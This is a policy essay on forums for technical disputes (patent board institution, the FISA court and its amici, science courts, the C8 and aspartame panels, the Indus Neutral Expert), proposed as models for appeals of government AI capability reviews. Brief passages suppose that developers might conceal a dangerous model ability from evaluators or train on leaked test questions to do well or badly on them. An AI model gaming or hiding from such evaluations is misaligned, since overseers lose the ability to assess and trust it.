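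The law lets the Director refuse a strong petition for reasons unrelated to whether the patent is valid, which is called a *discretionary denial*. Before 2025 the judges usually made these decisions, and their most common reason for refusing was that a court was about to hear the same dispute.

In March 2025, Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart took over decisions on discretionary denials from the judges. A panel then considered the merits of petitions that passed her review. She also added grounds for refusal, including the owner's "settled expectations" when a patent had long been in force. The share of petitions that led to a case fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third, according to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026).

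Her successor, John Squires, went further in October. In *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings* (Squires, 2025), he told the judges that he would make every institution decision himself, on both the merits and discretionary grounds. He would consult at least three judges, but in routine cases he would announce the result in a summary notice. The law firm Finnegan noted that the first such notice listed thirteen petitions by number and denied them all without further details.

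The office's own figures for the fiscal year to June 2026, in USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026), separate the two kinds of decision:

| Fiscal year (from October) | Denied at the Director's discretionary stage | Granted on merits or other grounds | Overall institution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate stage | No separate stage | 68% (740 of 1,087) |
| 2025 | 60% (304 of 505) | 66% (620 of 935) | 50% |
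| 2026, to June | 60% (407 of 681) | 75% (314 of 416) | 38% |

Petitions that reached the merits succeeded about as often as before, or slightly more often. Of the 509 denials in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, 407, or 80%, were discretionary. Weaker challenges and a stricter view of the technology therefore explain little of the fall. Success on the merits may have risen partly because the Director had already removed some weak petitions.

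Squires also changed his mind after opening cases. Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, counted 24 petitions that Squires denied on discretionary grounds after they had passed his discretionary review. In a dispute between Revvo Technologies and Cerebrum Sensor Technologies, he canceled a panel's decision to open a case because Revvo had read the patent differently in court. The judges reconsidered with his reasoning in mind and opened the case again, but he overruled them a second time.

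In another case, the judges had already ruled against a lottery ticket patent owned by Blackhawk Network. Squires found the challenger's expert unreliable, threw out the ruling and ended the case. He treated this as a decision about whether to institute review, which would bar the challenger from appealing. Stewart had done something similar to Verizon after it won a case. Both challengers appealed to the Federal Circuit anyway, and the appeals were pending in May 2026.

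The Federal Circuit has given challengers little help so far. In *In re Motorola Solutions* (2025), the board had agreed to hear several petitions, and Stewart reversed its decision after withdrawing the guidance that Motorola had relied on. The court refused to intervene because Congress had let the Director decide whether to hear a petition and had barred appeals of that decision. Challengers have also sued in the trial courts. Unified Patents, which files many challenges itself, counted 17 suits against Squires in 2026.

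The institution rate has since partly recovered. Unified Patents calculates that 57% of inter partes petitions decided from July to September 2026 led to a case. That was only 55 cases, compared with about 185 a quarter in fiscal 2024. Challengers had largely stopped filing. They submitted 20 petitions in April 2026, the fewest in any month of the board's history. Those who still file have probably learned which petitions Squires will accept.

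On November 10, Squires announced that he was giving decisions on the merits back to the judges. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) reports that Squires denied 15% of petitions on discretionary grounds in September, down from about 60% in June 2025. He still decides whether to deny a petition on discretionary grounds, so the judges see only the petitions he lets through. From November 16, a panel decides the merits of each of these petitions, and a new panel takes over if a case opens.

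Some of the new limits may become permanent. In October 2025 the office proposed a rule that would make challengers give up similar arguments in court and have the office refuse many petitions against claims that had survived an earlier challenge. The White House received a final version in July 2026, but the office had not issued it by mid-October. At that time, McDermott (2026) reported in *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* that supporters were pressing for it.

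### The officials' defense

Stewart's first justification was the backlog. The board must also decide appeals from inventors whose applications the office has rejected. Officials reported that the wait for these decisions fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%*. Freeing up judges probably contributed to this improvement.

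But some of the work moved elsewhere in the office, as challengers turned to *reexamination*, in which patent examiners review a patent again and the challenger has little further say. Unified Patents found that pending reexaminations rose from 627 in January 2025 to 1,367 in July 2026, while the number of examiners handling them fell. A backlog also explains why the office might hear fewer cases, but it doesn't explain which cases the office should refuse.

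Squires's main argument was about accountability. In USPTO's *An Open Letter From America's Innovation Agency* (2025), he wrote that Congress gave the power to open cases to the Director, whom the Senate confirms and the public can hold responsible. Judges who open cases create work for themselves, he argued, so the Board could appear to be "filling its own docket" even if it was not. He added that panels had at one point opened more than 95% of the cases that passed the discretionary stage.

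He is right about the statute, and *Arthrex* also supports giving a confirmed official the last word. The argument about self-interest is weaker, because one would expect a high rate if the Director had already removed the doubtful petitions. In his November memo, Squires wrote that the suspicion had "no basis in fact or reality". The public also needs to know an official's reasons to hold him responsible, and the summary notices contained almost none. Squires published fuller decisions in some cases, including one in May 2026 that set out his general approach to discretionary denials.

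The last defense is fairness to patent owners, who may have to defend the same patent several times. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) cites the office's figures that more than 80% of inter partes reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent. More than a third of petitions target a patent that someone had already challenged. One challenger's loss does not bind the next, so a small company can win repeatedly and still run out of money. C4IP advocates for stronger patents, and Stewart left the office in July 2026 for a lobbying job there, according to Unified Patents.

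Repeated challenges are a burden, and limiting them is reasonable. But Congress expected some overlap with lawsuits, since it gave companies a year after being sued to file a petition. Fairness to patent owners also can't explain every ground for refusal. In March 2026 Squires announced that he would consider how far the products in a dispute are made in the United States, which may be sensible trade policy but has no bearing on whether an invention was new.

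### Who decides which cases the experts hear

In 2025, a change in which petitions reached the board's judges cut the institution rate from about two-thirds to 38%. The judges were no less expert than before, and the test for a valid patent stayed the same. If a Director who wants to protect patents can keep a challenge from reaching the judges, he doesn't need to persuade a panel of engineers that the invention was new.

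The same power would do more damage in an AI tribunal. A company that the board turns away can still argue in court that a patent is invalid, usually when the owner sues it. If Congress sent every dispute over a capability determination to one tribunal, a developer that could not get a hearing there might have no other way to challenge the determination. The official controlling access might also work for the department that had restricted the model, and could refuse appeals from companies out of favor with the administration, or a research group's petition against a model the government wanted to use, without considering the technical evidence.

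Congress could prevent much of this by requiring the tribunal to hear every timely appeal that meets a stated standard. The tribunal would have few appeals to hear, so it would not need the patent office's broad power to turn cases away, which the office justifies by its backlog. Petitions from outsiders would need some screening, since a competitor could file weak ones just to delay a rival's model. The tribunal's members could do this themselves, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Congress would also have to prevent an official from doing what Squires did, which was to end a case halfway through by calling the decision a matter of institution.

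## A secret court: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Patent judges work mostly from published documents, but some of the most important evidence in an AI dispute may be classified, such as the government's test questions or intelligence about who has been using a model. The United States already has a court that handles classified evidence every week, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It decides whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists, and it usually hears only the government's side. At least three times the court relied on badly wrong information from the government, and each time someone other than its judges found the mistake.

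### Ordinary judges with a secret docket

Congress created the court in 1978, after Senate investigators found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. It began with seven judges, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, and now has 11. The Chief Justice picks them from among federal trial judges, with no further Senate vote. They serve part-time for up to seven years and can't be reappointed. They must come from at least seven federal judicial circuits, and at least three must live near Washington to handle emergencies.

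Appeals go to a review court of three judges, whom the Chief Justice also picks (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Supreme Court can hear a further appeal. Rulings of the surveillance court and the review court are normally classified, though the government reviews significant ones for release, often with passages blacked out.

The law doesn't require judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to know how telephone networks or computers work. A judge might spend one week on a drug trial in Ohio and the next deciding whether the FBI may copy a suspect's hard drive. The court hears a specialized class of cases in secret, but its judges are generalists, unlike the members of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

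The judges serve short terms, have other work and can't be reappointed, which gives some protection against capture. But one person chooses them all, and in 2013, ten of the 11 had first joined the federal bench as appointees of Republican presidents. The proceedings are also highly one-sided, since the same party appears in nearly every case, usually unopposed.

### From draft application to order

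Suppose the FBI wants to read the email of an engineer it believes works for a foreign intelligence service. It must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and is using, or is about to use, the email account. The court describes the next steps on its website.

Except in emergencies, Justice Department lawyers send the court a draft application at least seven days before they want a ruling. One judge is on duty each week, and the court's staff don't tell the government who it will be until the end of the preceding Friday, so that the lawyers can't wait for a friendlier judge. A staff lawyer, called a legal advisor, reads the draft and often phones the government with questions. The advisor then writes the judge an analysis that points out any weaknesses.

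The judge may be ready to approve the draft, or may want more facts, a hearing, or tighter conditions. The judge may also tell the government that part or all of the request will fail. The government can then add evidence, ask for less, or drop the application before filing a final version. If there is a hearing, the lawyer who prepared the application attends with a witness from the agency, but nobody represents the engineer.

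Judges also approve ordinary criminal wiretaps ex parte, because a suspect who knew about the tap would stop talking. But a defendant in a criminal case can usually see the wiretap application before trial and challenge it. People prosecuted with evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance almost never see the application in their case, so a false statement in it may go unchallenged.

The court has also approved surveillance on a much larger scale. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, a judge usually reviewed the government's rules once a year, covering both how it targeted foreigners abroad and how it handled what it collected. The judge did not rule on individual targets, who numbered about 350,000 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government sent drafts of its applications for this review about a month ahead,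 and several legal advisors worked on each.

### What the approval rate measures

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved at least some collection in all 250 and modified its orders in only eight. On these figures, the court appears to approve applications with little scrutiny.

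The federal courts' own statistics also count changes that judges demanded at the draft stage, and applications that the government gave up after learning that a judge would refuse. For applications to conduct electronic surveillance or physical searches, they look quite different:

| Year | Applications decided | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
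| 2024 | 307 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |

A change in how officials count also complicates comparisons over time. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, more than the 21 it rejected in the roughly 40 years before Donald Trump took office. Some of the increase probably reflects the new method, since the older figures mostly covered final applications.

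One would expect a high approval rate if government lawyers know what the judges require and don't file weak cases. The court also says that its judges have recently denied or modified applications more often than judges handling criminal wiretaps.

Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and led it from 2020, defended it at a privacy conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports him saying that judges require changes to about 20% of applications. They ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer. He added that the court had published more opinions during his time than before, and that most of its decisions are routine rulings on one target that don't produce an opinion.

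The figures support him on the narrow point that judges don't simply sign whatever they receive, but they are weaker evidence of how much the changes matter. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified whether the judge rewrote the description of a target, shortened the surveillance, or added a reporting requirement. It leaves out cases in which the judge's questions led the government only to supply more facts.

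Neither number measures whether the facts were true. When a judge asks who uses the computer, the FBI answers, and the judge has no independent way to check the answer.

### Three rulings built on wrong facts

From 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long. Analysts were allowed to search the archive only with numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. But the agency was also comparing each day's new records with an "alert list". In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list had met the test, although the government had told the court that all of them had.

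Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem that month, when NSA staff briefed them on the system, and reported it to the court within days. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that the agency had broken the rules "so frequently and systemically" that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the government get the court's approval for nearly every search. The NSA's explanation was that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The public learned of this in September 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the rulings.

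The second case concerned Section 702, under which the NSA was copying some internet traffic as it passed through major cables. In May 2011, while a renewal was pending, the government told the court that the equipment often picked up bundles of messages, some of which had nothing to do with a target. After Judge John Bates pressed for numbers, NSA staff reviewed a random sample of 50,440 items from the more than 13 million collected in six months. Bates concluded from the sample that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year.

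In October Bates held that the agency's handling of this material violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. He noted that it was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program. The NSA changed its rules, and he approved them the next month. Bates is a good example of a judge without technical training who handled technical evidence well. But the court had been approving the program since 2008 on a mistaken account of how it worked, and he could ask for a sample only after the government had told him about the problem.

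The third case was the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, which four judges in turn approved between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The FBI had not told the court that the CIA had approved Page as a contact, or that he had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had also relied on a dossier without disclosing that the dossier's main source had contradicted parts of it when the FBI interviewed him. During the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and he later pleaded guilty to a crime.

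Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

Horowitz's office had reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people, which a judge who has a week to handle many applications can't do. It had also begun its review because Page was in the news and members of Congress were arguing about him, whereas most targets never learn that they were targeted. When Horowitz's staff then checked a sample of applications about other people against the FBI's files, they found apparent errors in all 25 that they could check. Without that audit, nobody would have known whether the Page case was typical. The Justice Department later judged only a handful of the errors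 in the wider sample to be material, so the Page case may have been unusually bad.

In the two NSA cases, a judge who understood databases and network cables might have asked better questions earlier. In the Page case, the court lacked someone with access to the FBI's files and a reason to doubt its account, and technical training would not have helped.

### Outside advisers since 2015

After Snowden's leaks, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which required the court to keep a list of at least five people with security clearances who can serve as amici. Some are experts in privacy and surveillance law, and others are technologists who can help a judge understand a proposed method of collection or assess what the government says about it. A judge who faces a new or significant legal question must appoint one or explain why that isn't appropriate, and may appoint one in any other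 case. Unlike the technical advisers who tutor ordinary judges in private, amici can file briefs and argue at hearings.

In 2024 the courts made seven amicus appointments, which went to five people. The surveillance court received 352 applications of all kinds that year, not counting those under Section 702. Seven appointments may be enough, since most applications raise no new question of law. But with so few, amici hardly ever examine the facts about a particular target, and none took part in the Page applications.

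Amici have influenced rulings on legal questions. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages were inadequate. Boasberg agreed, and the review court upheld his ruling that the FBI had failed to keep proper records of those searches.

The court has sometimes gone without amici when it seemed to need them. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) lists three cases of "missing amici", including the Section 702 approval of 2016–2017, in which the government admitted that NSA analysts had been making prohibited searches for Americans' communications. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticized the agency's "institutional lack of candor" in not reporting the searches sooner. In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 to expand the role of amici, including in politically sensitive cases like Page's, but the bill never became law.

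Congress changed the rules in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The court must now appoint an amicus for each Section 702 review unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that amici should, where practicable, be expert in both civil liberties and intelligence collection, and that the court must normally rule within 60 days. The act also requires transcripts of hearings and lets certain congressional leaders attend them.

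Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, told Congress that the same law had made matters worse by limiting the issues that amici may address and favoring former government staff in their selection. Her first complaint is serious, because an adviser who can answer only the judge's questions is unlikely to find a problem that the judge hasn't noticed. Before a September 2024 ruling, for example, the amici briefed two legal questions that the court had set, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

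Amici can't appeal either. In the court's usual one-sided cases, only the government can. Congress might not be able to change this, because federal law normally allows an appeal only by someone the ruling has injured, and an amicus isn't injured when the court rejects its arguments.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of its part of the statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Surveillance continues under a one-year approval that the court reportedly gave in March. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill. The general rule on amici survives because it is in a different part of the statute, but the stronger 2024 rule will have no new Section 702 programs to apply to unless Congress acts.

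### When a company is on the other side

Phone and internet companies can contest the orders they receive, and these cases are the closest the court comes to a dispute between the government and an AI developer. In 2007 Yahoo refused to hand over customers' communications without individual warrants. The government asked the court to compel it, and later to fine it at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, first in the surveillance court and then in the review court. It had to argue without seeing some of the government's evidence, including the secret procedures that were supposed to protect its customers. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, later became one of the court's amici.

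Another company, whose name is still secret, had more success when it challenged a Section 702 order in 2022. It argued that it was not the kind of communications provider the law covered, and the court ruled in its favor after written arguments and a hearing. The review court agreed in 2023, and Congress widened the law's definition of a provider the next year.

Two cases are too few to show that opponents make the court more accurate. But the company in the 2022 case knew what its own equipment did and could correct the government's description, and in an ordinary application no engineer is present to do that.

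### Secrecy in federal AI testing

The government keeps its AI reviews secret from the public, but Congress has not set up a court to oversee them. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and the White House has not published the review framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued four departments and White House offices on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without telling anyone the rules.

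The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, though *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The two sides also agreed on a narrower list of documents. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

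One of these records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The office withheld it, citing national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. Most of the rest are emails to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that may have early access to a model, and the office treats the names as confidential business information. No court appears to have ruled on these reasons yet.

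Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and some questions might help attackers. But a seven-page framework probably doesn't contain the questions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The same approach could work for AI, so that a developer would know what ability triggers a review without seeing how the NSA tests for it.

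De Mooy also argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a finding it doesn't understand, and wants officials to explain their evidence and reasoning with only narrow deletions. The Protect Democracy suit won't settle how much developers may see, because it concerns what the public may read. A judge could uphold every refusal to disclose material to the public, and a developer could still be entitled to see more. Companies that take part in the reviews may already have the framework.

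### Why a developer can be in the room

Surveillance cases have one-sided hearings mainly because the government can't warn a suspected spy that it plans to read his email. That reason doesn't apply to a developer whose model the government has restricted, because the developer already knows about the restriction. The developer also knows how the model was trained, which tools help it and what its safeguards do, so excluding the developer would remove the party most likely to notice a bad test.

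The secrecy of particular evidence remains a problem, and different evidence needs different treatment. The government has little reason to hide a model's test outputs from its developer, who could use them to show that the evaluators used the wrong settings or that a supposed exploit doesn't work. Test questions are harder to disclose because the developer might train its next model on them. A few of the developer's engineers could get security clearances and inspect the questions under an order not to share them, and the government could retire any questions it had to reveal.

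Intelligence about foreign users is the hardest evidence to contest. In his June letter, Lutnick cited fears about foreign military intelligence users. If those fears rested on an intercepted message, Anthropic could not have seen it without putting the source at risk, and its engineers would have had no special knowledge to help them rebut it. A cleared amicus would be useful here, much as in the surveillance court.

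Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in cases like this. They see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss the case with that party afterward without permission. This would work poorly for a disputed AI test, because the lawyer could not ask the company's engineers whether the test made sense.

American courts already require some disclosure. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, give up wind farms near a Navy site. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. Ralls had already bought the farms, so it could argue that the government had taken its property. A developer that needs an export license might find it harder to show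 that it had lost property, so Congress would do better to write the right to see and answer unclassified evidence into law.

Having an opposing party in court doesn't solve every problem, because the party with the best information can still mislead the judges. In the phone-records case, that party was the NSA. In an AI case, it will often be the developer, which may know of an ability that the official tests missed and not want to disclose it. If officials have cleared the model and want to use it themselves, neither side will tell the judges that it is dangerous. An amicus could, but it would need more power than the surveillance court's amici have. It would need access to the model and its test records, a budget to run its own evaluations, and freedom to raise questions the judges had not asked.

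## Panels of scientists whose findings bind

On a *binding expert panel*, scientists answer a factual question, and the parties or the court must accept their answer. In the forums described so far, a judge or a senior official can overrule any technical experts involved.

Panels of scientists whose findings bind are rare. Three epidemiologists sat on one in the 2000s and decided which diseases thousands of people in West Virginia and Ohio could blame on a chemical that DuPont made and used. A French engineer is now deciding whether two Indian hydroelectric plants comply with a treaty with Pakistan. The idea of a court of scientists predates both cases and began with a proposal that the US government never tried.

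### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a corporate research laboratory, proposed an institution to settle factual disagreements among scientists who advise the government. He thought scientists who argue for a project should not also judge it. In 1976 a task force he led within an advisory group to President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure and called for an experiment. A journal later reprinted the task force's report as *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1993).

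Under Kantrowitz's proposal, a scientist would argue for each side of a dispute. These advocates would exchange lists of factual claims, and any claim that neither challenged would stand. They would try to settle the rest through mediation, then argue what remained at a hearing and question each other. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields with no stake in the result. They would rule only on the disputed claims and leave policy to elected officials. Their findings would have had no legal force, so Kantrowitz was counting on people to respect them.

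He argues that some public decisions depend on factual questions that scientists dispute, and that people can answer these questions separately from deciding what to do. In his view, open argument before neutral scientists exposes weak claims better than private advice does. He concludes that officials who start from a more reliable account of the facts will make better decisions, without scientists taking over the choice of policy.

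Martin (1977) defended most of this proposal in *The Proposed "Science Court"* (*Michigan Law Review*). He held that the hearing would establish what scientists don't know as well as what they do, and that each finding would hold only until new evidence arrived. Critics replied that cross-examination rewards good debaters, and that the word "court" would lead the public to treat a provisional finding as final.

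The one serious attempt to use a science court came in 1977, when the governor of Minnesota offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the state needed the line as well as whether the line was a health hazard, and the plan collapsed.

### Whether facts can be separated from values

The farmers had found the weakest step in the argument. Political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (Undark, 2022) that people can't debate the science separately from the policy it will serve.

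The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of this objection in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who checks a drug for a lethal impurity should demand more certainty than someone who checks belt buckles for defects. A panel that announces "this chemical is safe" has therefore judged how much risk is acceptable, even if its members discussed only data.

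Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. This answers much of Rudner's objection, but someone still has to choose what the probability is about. Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, suggested that such a court might judge whether the Reagan administration's missile defense program was technically feasible. Scientists could estimate how many warheads a system would stop, but they could not say whether it was "feasible" until somebody had decided how many it needed to stop, which depends on what the country wants the system for.

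A more practical reply is that the people who set up a panel can make these choices for it by specifying, in a signed document, what the scientists should measure and how sure they must be before they answer yes. The scientists will still make value judgments when they decide which studies to trust, but the people who set up the panel will have made the largest ones.

### The aspartame board

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something close to a science court in the dispute over aspartame, the artificial sweetener sold as NutraSweet. The agency approved aspartame in 1974 but suspended the approval after objections. It later convened a Public Board of Inquiry of three university scientists to decide whether aspartame could cause brain damage or brain tumors and whether the FDA should allow it.

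The board heard the evidence in early 1980. According to GAO, the board concluded that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but that the studies had not conclusively ruled out that it caused brain tumors. It voted 3–0 against approval until further research was done.

The FDA commissioner could review the board's decision. Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been commissioner for less than three months, overruled the board in July 1981. UPI (1987) reported that three of the six members of the team he had formed to help him were statisticians who shared the board's doubts about tumors. One of them had called the rat data "worrisome" in an internal memo.

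Hayes published his reasons at length in FDA's *Aspartame* (1981). One issue was how often the strain of rat used in the studies develops brain tumors without aspartame. If that rate is high, a few tumors in rats that ate aspartame mean little. This is a scientific question, and the board and Hayes could both defend their answers. But the law also required the maker, G.D. Searle, to show with reasonable certainty that the sweetener was harmless. People who agree on all the rat data can still disagree about how much certainty is reasonable.

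GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve aspartame. Of the 69 scientists who answered GAO's questionnaire, 12 had major concerns about aspartame's safety. Hayes may well have been right, since food regulators in most countries still allow it after decades of further research. A binding decision by the board would have kept a probably safe product off the market for longer. But the FDA had asked independent scientists for an answer and then rejected it, so people who distrusted the approval could point to a unanimous panel that agreed with them.

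### The C8 Science Panel

DuPont used the chemical C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. From the 1950s the plant released C8 into the air and the Ohio River, and it got into the drinking water of six communities. Residents sued. Their lawyers would have had to prove that C8 can cause particular human diseases, but hardly anyone had studied its effects on people outside factories.

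The two sides agreed in a settlement to let scientists find out, and a West Virginia court approved it in February 2005. The settlement covered people who had drunk water containing at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8 for a year or more. Lawyers for both sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland. The panelists had to be well qualified and independent of both sides, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science Panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*.

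The settlement also fixed the question the panel had to answer. The C8 Science Panel's *C8 Probable Link Reports* explain that a "probable link" meant that, given the available evidence, C8 exposure was more likely than not connected to a particular disease among the people covered. This definition set in advance how sure the panel had to be, whereas the aspartame board had to work that out for itself. It also put the burden of proof on the residents, because weak evidence and good evidence of no effect both led to a finding of "no probable link".

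An independent company first ran a survey from August 2005 to July 2006. It collected blood samples and medical histories from about 69,000 people, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, one of the residents' law firms. DuPont paid for the survey, and participants could earn $400 each, which helps explain the turnout.

One round of blood tests can't show whether the chemical or the disease came first. The panel therefore estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, the movement of C8 through air and groundwater, where the person had lived, and what water they drank. It also held follow-up interviews with about 32,000 adults, checked many of the illnesses they reported against medical records, studied workers at the plant, and reviewed research by others.

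The panel filed its reports with the court in four batches between December 2011 and October 2012, more than six years after the settlement. In its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012), it found a probable link between C8 and testicular and kidney cancer, but not the other cancers it considered. In other reports, it found probable links to ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure during pregnancy. It found no probable link to many other conditions, including birth defects, Parkinson's disease, lupus, type 1 diabetes, and coronary artery disease.

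These findings bound both sides. Residents could never sue DuPont over a disease for which the panel had found no link. DuPont gave up the right to dispute that C8 could cause the six linked conditions in the people covered, though it could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness. It also had to keep paying for water treatment and fund up to $235 million of medical monitoring.

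About 3,500 people with linked diseases sued. DuPont argued that the panel had found a link in the community as a whole, not in everyone with a low level of exposure. Judge Edmund Sargus, who was handling the cases in Ohio, ruled in 2014 that the settlement didn't allow this argument. Juries decided a few cases, starting with a $1.6 million verdict for a woman who had had kidney cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its spinoff Chemours settled the rest for $671 million.

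Unlike the breast implant panel, which only advised, the C8 panel made binding findings. Judges and juries therefore never had to decide whether the science was sound, and a wealthy company could not force them to. The panel also produced much of what scientists now know about C8 and human health.

The drawbacks were delay and finality. Some residents died while they waited. Someone with Parkinson's disease can't reopen the panel's 2012 finding, even if better studies contradict it. Martin's science court would have let new evidence displace old findings, but DuPont would have had little reason to sign a settlement that worked that way.

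### The Neutral Expert for the Indus rivers

The C8 panel dissolved after answering its questions, whereas the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, has a permanent procedure for technical questions and a separate one for legal disputes. Each country appoints a commissioner for the rivers, normally an engineer, and the two first try to settle any question. If they fail, either can send a "difference" on a listed technical subject to a Neutral Expert, a highly qualified engineer whose decision is binding. Anything else is a "dispute" and can go to a Court of Arbitration, a panel of lawyers and engineers.

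This worked fairly well the first time. In May 2005 the World Bank, which has a role in appointments under the treaty, chose a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, to rule on India's Baglihar dam. He held five meetings with the two governments and visited the site and a scale model, according to the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*.

Part of the argument was about *pondage*, the water a plant may store briefly to generate power when demand is highest. India planned for 37.5 million cubic meters, and Pakistan calculated that the treaty allowed 6.22 million. In February 2007 Lafitte set the limit at 32.56 million, as Water Power Magazine reported. He also required the dam to be 1.5 meters lower. Dawn's *We are happy, says Indian minister* records that both governments claimed victory.

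Lafitte had to interpret the treaty to decide on the dam's design. He accepted that India could draw down the reservoir to flush out silt. In 2013 a Court of Arbitration, ruling on another plant, held that the treaty generally forbids this, though it did not change his decision on Baglihar.

That ruling gave both countries a reason to care about which forum they used. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration to rule on the designs of two more Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. It wanted principles that would govern all of India's future plants on these rivers. A few weeks later India asked for a Neutral Expert to examine largely the same designs. Sanan (2025), in *The Indus Waters Treaty*, recounts Pakistan's complaint that India had copied its case and removed the legal parts.

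The World Bank paused both requests in December 2016 and let them proceed in 2022. It appointed a French engineer, Michel Lino, as Neutral Expert. The Court of Arbitration ruled in 2023 that it could hear Pakistan's case, and Lino ruled in January 2025 that he could hear India's. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) summarizes his reasoning. The treaty lists "whether or not the design of a Plant conforms" to its criteria as a question for the expert, and Lino regarded any legal interpretation needed to answer it as incidental.

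The Court of Arbitration did not make the division between its role and the Neutral Expert's any clearer. In August 2025 it held that its awards control later Neutral Experts, while an expert's decision binds only on the particular plant and question. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) describes a ruling on a "further technical question", how to calculate pondage, which was also before Lino. The court had some technical expertise, since its members include a hydrologist and a water engineer, but only Lino had inspected the disputed plants, because India had boycotted the court.

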